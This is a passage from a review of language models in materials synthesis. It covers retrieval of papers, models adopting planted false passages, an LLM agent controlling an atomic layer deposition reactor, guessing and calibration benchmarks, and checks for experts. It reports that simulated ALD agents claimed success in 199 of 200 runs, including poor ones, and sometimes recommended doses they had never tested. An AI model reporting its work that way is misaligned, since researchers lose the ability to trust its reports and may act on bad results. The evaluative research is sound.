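Other laboratories' results give a rough idea of what to expect from such a set. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as on or near the convex hull. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and annealed some of the products for a week at 1,000 °C.

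The team counted a synthesis as a success only if the predicted structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds qualified: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. A fourth, YCoSi₃, formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. The team later searched the literature more thoroughly and found that three of the other targets were already known compounds.

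Ten of the 34 formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal. A calculation assigns each element its own positions, but in a real solid two similar metals may occupy the same set of positions at random. The only sign of this may be one missing diffraction line, as in Hf₂MoIr, where the line that would show molybdenum and iridium in separate positions was absent.

A reported success rate can depend heavily on whether disordered products count, as it did for the A-Lab at Berkeley. In 2023, its team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues reexamined the diffraction data and concluded that none were new, and that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The A-Lab team later revised the count to 36 of 57 and explained that "new" meant new to its prediction system and that it had counted partly disordered products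 as successes.

The choice of targets matters at least as much. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a study by Gautier and colleagues in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds, none reported before, formed in the predicted structure. Gautier's group chose its targets from one family of compounds whose chemistry is well understood by specialists, and the group itself calculated the competing phases for each set of elements. In a separate study, six oxide systems were predicted to contain new compounds, but only one produced any, and those were not the predicted ones.

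Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest avoiding some failures by checking targets with an existing program that estimates from a formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. The program gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that came out as disordered versions, and 18 to 20% for the three new compounds. A low probability does not guarantee success, because several targets rated at 1% separated into mixtures of other phases.

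If a synthesis is tried only once and fails, researchers cannot tell whether the target material cannot be made or the recipe was wrong. Di Gianluca and colleagues used arc melting for every synthesis, and Prein and colleagues tried each oxide once. Altrove's later experiment tested 30 sets of conditions for each target, which comes closer to distinguishing these two explanations.

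## Connecting models to literature, calculations and instruments

A synthesis plan can fail because the model lacked a paper, a reaction energy, an earlier result or a description of the equipment. Developers can connect the model to software that supplies any of these. Each connection corrects some errors but can introduce new ones.

### Retrieving papers about graphene

Cho, Osvaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in materials science*, tested how much retrieval helps with questions about making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. They collected 300 papers and kept the sections that describe the synthesis. Software converted each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It did the same for each question and compared the lists using this formula:

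similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The five closest texts went into the prompt with the question.

A graphene specialist wrote 20 questions, including eight on the main production methods and four on mechanisms. Two models answered them with and without the papers. Nine experts graded the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which system had written them, with three experts grading each answer.

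| Model | Without papers | With papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6.37 | 6.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.68 | 6.68 |

Qwen2.5-7B is small enough for a laboratory to run on its own computer, and when given the papers it scored higher than Gemini did without them. But the test had only 20 questions and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so Gemini's half-point gain could easily be chance. Qwen's one-point gain is more convincing, though not conclusive.

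The search found little useful text for one of the questions about mechanism. Cho and colleagues attribute this to similarity matching. The choice of text may also have contributed, because authors usually explain mechanisms outside the methods section. For another question, Gemini and Qwen received the same relevant passages. Gemini's answer mostly followed them, but Qwen's included reasoning the passages did not support.

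GPT-4o also graded the answers. The average score it gave was close to the experts', but it rated Gemini's answers slightly lower when Gemini had the papers than when it did not. A laboratory that relied on GPT-4o's grades would have concluded that retrieval did not help Gemini.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a 2026 model. A stronger model may need retrieved papers less for standard facts, but its training data still won't include later work, such as the flux method for LaNiO₃. The choice of papers also matters. In the cuprate study, NotebookLM did best with an expert collection. *Closed-Loop Solid-State Synthesis Planning* applies retrieval to furnace recipes. Its system draws on 4,407 papers, revises recipes after laboratory feedback, and has helped make candidate battery electrolytes such as LiCr(SeO₃)₂.

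### When the retrieved text is wrong

A published recipe can contain a misprint, and extraction software can copy the wrong temperature. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models respond to such errors. They asked 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts, and supplied documents in which they had changed the answer. When GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it switched to the document's wrong answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

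The models were more likely to accept small errors than large ones. GPT-4o initially gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of one drug, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but rejected 300 mg. A firing temperature that is wrong by 100 °C would probably look as plausible as the 45 mg dose. The models also adopted a document's answer more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own, as they might for a little-known growth-per-cycle value.

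Newer models still adopt false answers from passages they are given, and the wording of the prompt strongly affects how often. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) planted false answers in passages about news events. When the prompt allowed GPT-5.1 to use both the passage and its own knowledge, the model adopted the false answer on 43% of questions about events that predated the end of its training data. The figure rose to 75% when the prompt told the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to treat it as the main source. That prompt also reduced accuracy with true passages from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

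A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the checking prompt. Accuracy with true passages stayed about the same as under the first prompt.

This remedy depends on the model having learned the correct answer in training. Under the first prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers about events after its training data ended. The warning was tested on such events only with o4-mini, an older model, whose rate fell from 82% to 75%. Questions about unfamiliar compounds pose the same problem, because the model has learned little that it can use to check the document. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods that always favor one source do well either when documents are right or when they are wrong, but not in both cases.

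Another approach is to make the model state the disagreement before resolving it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash give the passage's answer and its own, identify the claim on which they differed, and then decide between them. Accuracy with altered passages rose from 63% to 78%. Simply instructing the model to override the passage when it contradicted established facts achieved 73.5%, so the extra steps account for only part of the gain. Gemini scored 45% with no passage, so even the altered passages contained useful information.

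None of these tests covers materials synthesis, so the rates for furnace temperatures or gas doses could be quite different.

### What reaction energies can rule out

An agent can also send a proposed reaction to a program that calculates its energy change. The program needs the precursors, the products, the temperature and the furnace gas, and it calculates:

ΔG(reaction) = ΔG(products) − ΔG(starting materials)

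If the calculated ΔG is clearly positive, the reaction cannot proceed by itself under those conditions, so the agent can discard the route without an experiment. A competing reaction with a more negative ΔG suggests that an impurity may form, but it does not rule out the route. The usual precursors for barium titanate have such a competing reaction, yet most published syntheses that start from them report no impurity.

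The gas can change the verdict. Carbonates release carbon dioxide, which makes up only about 0.04% of fresh air. Compared with a furnace full of carbon dioxide at the same total pressure, fresh air at 1,000 kelvin makes the reaction more favourable by:

RT ln(1 ÷ 0.0004) ≈ 65 kJ per mole of carbon dioxide

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. An agent that ignores this term could reject a route that works in an ordinary furnace. A database that lacks a competing phase causes the opposite error, making a poor route appear to give a pure product.

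Reaction energies cannot tell a chemist how long to heat the powder. Staley and colleagues had to deal with this when they built their niobium–oxygen simulator. They took the stable phases from a thermodynamic database, but they needed laboratory measurements of niobium oxidation to set the reaction rate:

k = k₀ × e^(−Eₐ ÷ RT)

Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier atoms must overcome to react or move. The group used a measured value of 95.4 kJ per mole and set k₀ to match the reported speed of oxidation at 900 kelvin. If the barrier were 20 kJ per mole higher, the reaction would take about 14 times as long at that temperature, even with all reaction energies unchanged.

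An agent that checked only ΔG could also have approved GPT-4o's suggestion of sulfur hexafluoride for growing magnesium fluoride. The gas's reaction with water would release a great deal of energy, but the barrier is too high for the two to react at ordinary temperatures.

### A language model inside a statistical optimizer

In Altrove's simulated searches, the language model made better first choices than the Gaussian process but learned less from the results. One way to combine their strengths is to have the language model describe the experiments and the Gaussian process choose among them. In *GOLLuM*, Ranković and Schwaller (2025) built such a system at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL).

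A chemist lists the possible experiments, and a template turns each one into text. The language model converts the text into an embedding. The Gaussian process then predicts similar results for experiments with similar embeddings. Its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of results fall within the stated 90% ranges.

An ordinary model's embeddings may not suit this assumption, since two reactions can look alike on paper and have very different yields. Ranković and Schwaller therefore train the language model and the Gaussian process together to maximize:

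log p(y) = −½ × (yᵀK⁻¹y + log|K| + n log 2π)

Here y contains the n results so far, and K records how similar each pair of experiments is. The first term penalizes similarities that fit the results badly, and the second penalizes unnecessary flexibility. Training moves experiments with similar results closer together.

They tested the system on 3,955 Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, a common way to join nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms, using yields that chemists had already measured. The reactions make five products, with about 790 reactions for each. In 50 steps, the system found 43% of the best reactions (the top 5%), or about 17 of 40 for an average product. When the embeddings stayed fixed, it found 24%, or nine or ten of the 40. Random choice would find two or three.

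Ranković, Griffiths and Schwaller published an expanded version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026. It covers 23 tasks, including some from materials science, according to the review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025, since revised). The method ranked first on average and matched conventional Bayesian optimization with over 40% fewer experiments. In EPFL's *An AI capable of doubt can optimize scientific discovery*, Schwaller says the method lets chemists start a campaign on the first day instead of spending six months working out how to describe the experiments numerically.

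Language-based embeddings will save fewer experiments where chemists already have good numerical descriptions. According to the review, the embeddings are less attractive if an ordinary Gaussian process needs equally few experiments. This may be true of a furnace campaign with five well-understood settings.

Because the chemist supplies the candidates, this system cannot recommend an invented process, but it also cannot suggest a good one that the chemist overlooked. In *Large Language Models as Generative Bayesian Policies*, the language model also generates candidates, and a Gaussian process assesses them. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method that needs no further training. They include earlier results in an existing model's prompt and obtain predictions with uncertainty estimates.

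### From a typed request to a gas channel

At Argonne National Laboratory, Yanguas-Gil, Jones, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Design and performance of AI agents interfacing with an atomic layer deposition tool*, connected a language model to a working ALD reactor. Suppose a researcher types "Grow ten cycles of alumina", and the reactor has trimethylaluminium on channel 1, diethylzinc on channel 2 and water on channel 3. (The channel numbers are illustrative.) The request passes through four steps:

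1. Software adds a description of the reactor, including the gas on each channel, and sometimes a list of earlier experiments.
2. The language model selects trimethylaluminium and water. It returns a structured instruction with precursor channel 1, co-reactant channel 3 and ten cycles.
3. A conventional program reads the instruction and calls the matching function in a small Python library.
4. The library sends the command to the reactor's control software, which operates the valves.

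A language model can take several seconds to reply, which is far too slow to time a valve. The control software therefore handles the timing, in steps as short as 10 milliseconds, and the team found that the AI interface did not noticeably slow it down.

This design makes some hallucinations harmless. A model might recommend an unsuitable gas, but the reactor cannot deliver one that isn't connected. If the model selects the wrong gas from those that are connected, however, the experiment will run with that gas.

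The team tested the agent with direct instructions, which named the gases, and with 30 process-identification challenges, which named only the desired result. Some challenges required a doped film, which alternates two ALD processes. Software compared each instruction with the correct one, so the test did not need the reactor. The team ran every identification challenge five times. Yanguas-Gil gives the average scores in his August 2026 review, on a scale from 0 to 1:

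| Model | Direct instructions | Process identification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o followed every direct instruction correctly, so its lower score on process identification reflects weaker knowledge of the chemistry. The scores of GPT-5 and o3 differ by less than one challenge out of 30, which means little. The review includes no scores for models released in 2026.

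The models did worse on processes that are rare in the literature and on those with counterintuitive chemistry, such as using an oxidant to grow a pure metal. For example, chemists can grow rhodium from an organic rhodium compound and oxygen. The oxygen burns away the organic part of the compound, and rhodium is unreactive enough to remain a metal. A model that relies on the common association between oxygen and oxide films would choose the wrong co-reactant. Answers also varied most on the hardest challenges, so one correct reply is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

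### Optimizing doses in a simulated reactor

Choosing the gases still leaves the dose times to find. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, had agents based on o3 and GPT-5 do this in a simulated reactor. In each round, an agent could request several experiments, read the resulting growth per cycle, and either continue or declare the process optimized. For a simple process, the simulator calculates:

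growth per cycle = G₀ × (1 − e^(−k₁t₁)) × (1 − e^(−k₂t₃)) ÷ (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₃)))

G₀ is the saturated growth, t₁ and t₃ are the precursor and co-reactant dose times, and k₁ and k₂ are the rate constants of the two surface reactions. In one of the five processes, k₁ is 1 per second and k₂ is 4 per second. Doses of 0.2 seconds each give 16% of the saturated growth, while 4 seconds of precursor and 1.5 seconds of co-reactant give 98%.

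The five processes differed in how quickly each gas saturated the surface, how sharply growth levelled off and how much film a cycle added. The agents started from a guess of either 0.2 or 2 seconds for both doses, with ten runs for every combination of process, model and guess. The table shows two of the processes, with the standard deviation between runs after each dose:

| Process and model | Starting guess | Precursor dose | Co-reactant dose | Share of saturated growth | Experiments |
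|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, GPT-5 | 0.2 s | 0.87 ± 0.11 s | 1.1 ± 0.2 s | 97% | 11 |
| Fast, GPT-5 | 2 s | 1.8 ± 0.4 s | 1.8 ± 0.3 s | 99% | 5 |
| Slow, o3 | 0.2 s | 3.2 ± 1.0 s | 3.6 ± 0.7 s | 92% | 26 |
| Slow, o3 | 2 s | 5.3 ± 0.9 s | 4.8 ± 0.9 s | 99% | 10 |
| Slow, GPT-5 | 0.2 s | 2.5 ± 0.9 s | 3.2 ± 0.5 s | 86% | 18 |
| Slow, GPT-5 | 2 s | 5.5 ± 0.8 s | 4.7 ± 0.6 s | 99% | 8 |

Across all five processes, half the runs ended within about 2% of saturated growth and three-quarters within about 5%. The doses varied much more than the growth because the growth curve is nearly flat near saturation.

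The agents reported success in 199 of the 200 runs, including all ten in which GPT-5's average growth was 14% below saturation, so their reports were almost useless for telling good results from poor ones. Some agents also recommended doses they had never tried, in three of ten runs in one set and four of ten in another. Software could catch this by running the recommended doses before accepting them.

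A harder test added growth that never levels off, as happens when some of the second gas remains in the chamber during the precursor dose. With extra growth of 0.3 nanometres per minute, o3 identified the problem in three of ten runs, compared with six at 0.48 and five at 0.6.

The agents often did not try long enough doses to see that the process was not self-limiting. If growth continues at 0.3 nanometres per minute, extending a dose from one second to two adds only 0.005 nanometres to a cycle of about 0.1, which can look like the last stage of saturation. Extending it to 15 seconds adds 0.07 nanometres. In one run, growth rose from 0.103 to 0.246 nanometres per cycle as the dose increased from 0.8 to 15 seconds, and the agent correctly concluded that the process was not self-limiting. Yanguas-Gil found that the agents' reasoning was largely sound, but their choice of experiments could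 leave them without the evidence they needed.

Hints made the search more efficient without changing the final doses much. On one process, o3 needed 21 experiments on average with no starting guess, but 13 when told that the precursor had a low vapour pressure. Giving the agent its earlier reasoning made little difference. For routine optimization of self-limiting processes, Yanguas-Gil sees no significant advantage in using a language model over rule-based programs or conventional machine learning. Its benefit is that a researcher can state the request and any hints in ordinary words.

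### Five stages of testing

The August 2026 review recommends testing models in five stages before trusting them with equipment. The table sorts the tests that the review cites into those stages:

| Stage | Test for ALD | Tests for other synthesis techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open questions graded by experts | ALDbench | Graphene questions |
| 2. Large question sets marked by software or a model | None cited | Mostly metallurgy, in MaScQA and MatSciBench |
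| 3. Direct instructions to a tool | Requests that name the gases | None cited |
| 4. Challenges that name only the desired result | 30 process-identification challenges | None cited for a specific tool |
| 5. Repeated experiments on a simulated tool | Dose optimization | None cited |

Stages 3, 4 and 5 therefore appear to be empty for most synthesis techniques. Solid-state synthesis has partial substitutes for the last two. Tests of precursor choice resemble stage 4, but they don't require the model to control a furnace. Staley and colleagues' simulator is an early version of stage 5 for a single pair of elements.

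Developers would need to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, since any of these can alter the results. Yanguas-Gil also wants tests of whether a slightly reworded request changes the answer, and whether an agent can fail safely by stopping or asking for clarification. The ALD scores do not measure safe failure. An agent should decline to run the reactor if none of the connected gases can produce the requested film, but a test that rewards only the correct growth instruction cannot show whether it would.

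## How experts can be misled and how they can check an answer

The ALD agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, including the poor ones, so the researcher had to tell good results from bad. Researchers can do that best in their own specialty, where they least need to ask a model. A specialist in fluoride films would immediately reject sulfur hexafluoride for magnesium fluoride. If the same specialist needs a firing schedule for a ceramic, they will know enough of the vocabulary to follow a fluent answer but may not know the compound well enough to notice what is missing.

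### How well experts judge an answer

Nobody appears to have published a study that observes chemists accepting or rejecting a model's answers. The closest evidence is a University of Notre Dame survey reported in *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Over 10% of the graduate student researchers surveyed regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. Since 3 is only the midpoint, these ratings don't indicate blind trust. Trust ratings also can't show what people do, because someone who claims to distrust a model may still copy a temperature it suggests into a furnace program.

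Evidence on whether experts notice errors comes from other professions. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two meteorologists scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. One had led a published review of the articles, and the other studies severe storms but had no part in the review.

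The lead author's average scores ranged from 3.3 for the worst synthesis to 4.3 for the best, while the second expert's ranged only from 2.8 to 2.9. Someone from a closely related field may find it harder to tell a good answer from a mediocre one, which would explain the narrower range, but the two experts may also just grade differently.

Even the expert closest to the subject could overrate an answer by only reading it. The lead author gave the synthesis from NotebookLM an average of 4.2 for accuracy, but then looked up its two direct quotations and found that both were cited incorrectly. One came from a referee's comment, not the cited article. The other had the wrong page number, although it came from a paper the lead author had written.

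Checking quotations would not have revealed some other errors. One synthesis called the plume a warm, moist layer, as several of the 102 articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader would have to know the 1968 paper to notice the mistake.

Experts also disagree among themselves, so a specialist who reads an answer unlike their own cannot easily tell a mistake from an ordinary difference of opinion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with specialists who appraised papers on how microbes cause cancer. The models' long answers overlapped with an individual expert's about as much as two experts' answers overlapped with each other. When a question allowed several choices, the three experts usually gave three different responses.

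### Guessing instead of declining to answer

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures how often a model guesses. Its questions cover law, health, business, software, the humanities and science, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

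Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out every question the model got right. A chemist holding a definite answer wants to know something else, which is how often such answers turn out to be wrong. The company's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, makes it possible to work this out for three models:

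| Model | Guessing rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

The last column ignores partial answers. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three models, but about one in five of its definite answers was wrong, compared with one in 24 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude might suit a chemist who wants ideas to look up, but a chemist about to act on an answer, for example by connecting a gas cylinder, might prefer Gemini for its lower error rate.

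None of the questions is specifically about synthesis, so the rates for growth per cycle or firing temperatures could be quite different. The 50% from Artificial Analysis is also not comparable with the hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that the post first gave a rate of 4.2% and a few hours later 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates.

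Models have improved, though not steadily. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that in November 2025 the best models gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones on an earlier version of the test. Gemini 4 Carbon now has a net score of 54. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) also recorded a fall in the guessing rate, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that judged Altrove's recipes, to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more often than its predecessor.

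Ordinary exams reward guessing, since a blank scores nothing and a lucky guess scores a point. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, a guess pays only when it is more likely right than wrong. In a laboratory the penalty is often larger. If a correct suggestion saves a day and a wrong one wastes four, the suggestion has to be right more than 80% of the time:

break-even probability = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

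### Stated confidence

A chemist might ask the model how sure it is. The answer helps only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested this on 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average over all questions of:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Consider three hypothetical models that each answer 70% of the questions correctly. The first always gives a confidence of 99% and scores 0.29. The second always gives 70% and scores 0.21. The third gives 95% for half of the questions and 45% for the other half, is right at exactly those rates, and scores 0.15. The second model's confidence matches its overall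 accuracy, but only the third model's confidence helps a chemist decide which answers to look up.

In the test, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. A chemist therefore cannot assume that a model that answers more chemistry questions correctly also gives more reliable confidence estimates.

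A laboratory can measure how a model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy in the laboratory's own field. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to do this, used there for water engineering. The researchers showed each model a question and the answer it had chosen, asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and then calculated the accuracy at each rating. An atomic layer deposition (ALD) group could do the same with processes it has already run. If a model rated 20 answers 5 and 12 were right, the estimated accuracy at that rating would be 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

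The wording of an answer also conveys confidence. Al Kalbani and colleagues told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still used the phrase "absolute consensus". The lead author found that all three tools gave unusually confident answers to questions about where the literature agreed.

### Papers an expert would have cited

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared literature searches by people and by models for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic chose up to 50 papers. In mid-2025, students with no experience of the project gave the same background and goal to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

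The experts chose 194 papers in total. Papers chosen by both the experts and a model made up between 2.2% and 5.4% of their combined list, depending on the model. This measure understates the agreement because the models' lists were often longer than the experts', which enlarges the combined list, and because a paper counted as shared only if both sides had put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". The models found between 6% and 9% of the papers the experts chose.

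The experts had also missed relevant references, since they judged more than 100 of each model's additional references to be relevant. Only 6% of the combined list was irrelevant for ChatGPT Deep Research, compared with 31% for Gemini. The models seemed to select papers that matched the project's keywords, while the experts also cited foundational work and papers from neighbouring fields.

Of 641 references that only the models had suggested, 22 did not exist and 408 had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. These errors may be disappearing. In July 2026 the group repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and none of the 40 references they checked contained an error. But the newer model found only four of the 14 papers the project's expert had chosen, the same number as ChatGPT-4o.

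Some omissions occur because the tools lack access to a research library. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked five tools to find the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. The best, OpenAI's Codex, found 42, and all five together found 57. When the researchers repeated the search with the tools logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

Older papers were harder to find. Wiley holds articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so phrase searches cannot match their text, and the tools found two of the 11 such articles in the set. The same problem would hide the pre-2000 sulfide recipes that the Berkeley text-mining project missed. If a model reports no precedent for a sulfide, it may have searched only the papers whose text it could access.

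### Hazards a model leaves out

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on laboratory safety. GPT-4o correctly answered up to 87% of 632 text-only multiple-choice questions. The models did worse when they had to list the dangers in 404 laboratory scenarios themselves, and none covered more than 68% of the expected points.

In one scenario, students heated ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The expected answer named fire, burns from hot containers or spilled solvent, and the health effects of breathing the vapour. GPT-4o described several ways the vapour might catch fire but mentioned neither of the other dangers. Every item on its list was sensible, so a reader who did not already have the other dangers in mind would find the list hard to fault.

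On average, the models covered 70% of the expected points about common hazards but only 53% of those about improper operation. GPT-4o-mini scored highest overall, largely because it wrote longer lists. With a fixed number of hazards per answer, the larger GPT-4o scored higher. Supplying reference documents made most models noticeably less accurate, perhaps because general safety text drew attention away from the details of the scenario.

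These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and no scores seem to be available for current models, which may well mention the burns and the vapour. The same omission could occur in materials synthesis. For example, a recipe for a lead compound could add extra lead oxide to replace what evaporates but not mention that someone could inhale the lead oxide vapour.

### How small errors add up

A recipe needs several choices to be right together. Suppose a model picks the precursors, their ratio, the temperature, the time and the atmosphere, and each choice is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole recipe is right with a probability of:

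0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

An expert who checks only one or two of the choices in a recipe would probably find them correct and think well of the recipe, even though it has a 41% chance of containing an error. For the whole recipe to be right 90% of the time, each choice would have to be right 98% of the time.

Errors in a real recipe are rarely independent. If the model has misunderstood which compound the chemist wants, all five choices may be wrong at once. Suppose this happens in 8% of answers and the remaining errors are independent. Each choice can still be right 90% of the time overall, but the complete recipe is now right 82% of the time. If the five choices are always right or wrong together, the figure is 90%, and if no answer contains more than one error, it is 50%.

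The choices in a recipe also depend on one another. Barium peroxide and barium carbonate are both reasonable precursors for YBCO, but a heating time taken from a peroxide recipe would leave the carbonate mixture unreacted. A model can therefore produce a bad recipe by combining parts of two good ones. But some compounds, such as barium cerate, can still form when the temperature is quite wrong.

The 90% figure is only an illustration, and it is high for unfamiliar materials. Dong and colleagues report that eleven leading models succeeded between 13.5% and 19.0% of the time on alloy tasks that required them to predict an unknown response by applying their knowledge to stated conditions.

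### Seven checks, from cheap to expensive

Raising even some of the choices to near certainty helps. If a chemist confirms the precursors and the ratio so that each is right 99% of the time, and leaves the other three at 90%, the chance of a fully correct recipe rises from 59% to 71%. The checks below start with those that take a minute and end with an experiment:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
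|---|---|---|
| Ask again in a fresh session | A guess that changes from one answer to the next | An error the model makes every time |
| Reverse the order of the options | A choice that depends on position | A wrong rule applied consistently |
| Demand a source and read it | An invented process or a misquoted value | A mistake in the paper, or a better paper that the search did not find |
| Test stoichiometry and reaction energy | A missing element, a wrong weight or a reaction that cannot proceed | Evaporation and slow reactions |
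| Consult a process database | A combination nobody has reported | A new process that would work, or a published one that often fails |
| Have a hazard review | A danger the plan does not mention | A safe recipe that makes the wrong product |
| Run a small trial | Most faults that spoil the product at that scale | A lucky result, or trouble in larger batches |

An expert can check an answer by asking the same question again in a new session. In the same session, the earlier answer becomes part of the prompt and influences the next one. If a model were guessing evenly among five plausible temperatures, answers from three new sessions would all agree only 4% of the time. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) agents varied most between runs on the hardest challenges, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, since a model can repeat a widespread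 misconception as reliably as a fact.

Agreement from a second company's model does not independently confirm an answer, because both models may have learned from the same papers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, the models' answers overlapped more with one another than with the experts' answers, and more than the experts' answers overlapped with one another.

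Asking again with the options reversed works as a check only for questions that offer a choice, such as which of two recipes to try first. Even then, as in Altrove's test, an answer that stays the same may only mean that the model is applying a simple rule, such as choosing the hotter recipe.

To check an answer against its sources, a chemist can ask for a table that gives the paper, exact sentence and page for each claim. A short script can then search the papers for each sentence, as Al Kalbani and colleagues did with three databases of this kind. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the cited article. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for more than half of the others.

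A real quotation may still not support the claim. Even with the full articles, the tools classified between 40% and 79% of the articles that mentioned the plume only in passing as substantial treatments of it. A chemist therefore has to read enough of a paper to see whether its authors used the precursor themselves or only named it in the introduction. It also helps to check how they identified the product.

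**Balancing the equation.** For lithium cobalt oxide made from lithium carbonate and cobalt oxide, the balanced equation is:

3 Li₂CO₃ + 2 Co₃O₄ + ½ O₂ → 6 LiCoO₂ + 3 CO₂

Making 10 g of product requires 3.78 g of the carbonate and 8.20 g of the oxide. Someone who overlooked that each formula unit of the carbonate contains two lithium atoms would calculate 7.55 g of carbonate, twice the right amount. The equation also shows that the reaction consumes oxygen, so there is reason to question a recipe that calls for firing this mixture in argon.

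The same arithmetic would make the one-to-one ratio that gave an impure film of bismuth ferrite look correct, because the equation omits the bismuth that evaporates. It might even lead a cautious newcomer to remove the extra bismuth from a recipe that needs it. Reaction energies provide a further check, but they cannot show whether a reaction is fast enough.

A chemist can check a suggested process for atomic layer deposition (ALD) by searching the literature for the film together with both the precursor and the co-reactant. Searching for the full combination matters because GPT-4o tended to list precursors and co-reactants as if they were interchangeable. It would have exposed the problem with the fluorine sources GPT-4o suggested for magnesium fluoride. Finding no match is stronger evidence against a suggestion when the source covers that class of materials well. The Berkeley collection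 covers oxides far better than nitrides, so the absence of a nitride recipe is hardly evidence against it. A published route may also give an impure product, as the usual route to bismuth ferrite may often do.

Someone who knows the equipment should review the complete plan for hazards before anyone weighs a powder, however well the plan did on the earlier checks. The four headings that Zhou and colleagues used make a reasonable outline: common hazards, improper operation, effects on the laboratory environment and the most likely accidents. The reviewer should list the hazards before looking at the model's list, because someone who starts from a fluent list of fire risks may overlook other kinds of hazard.

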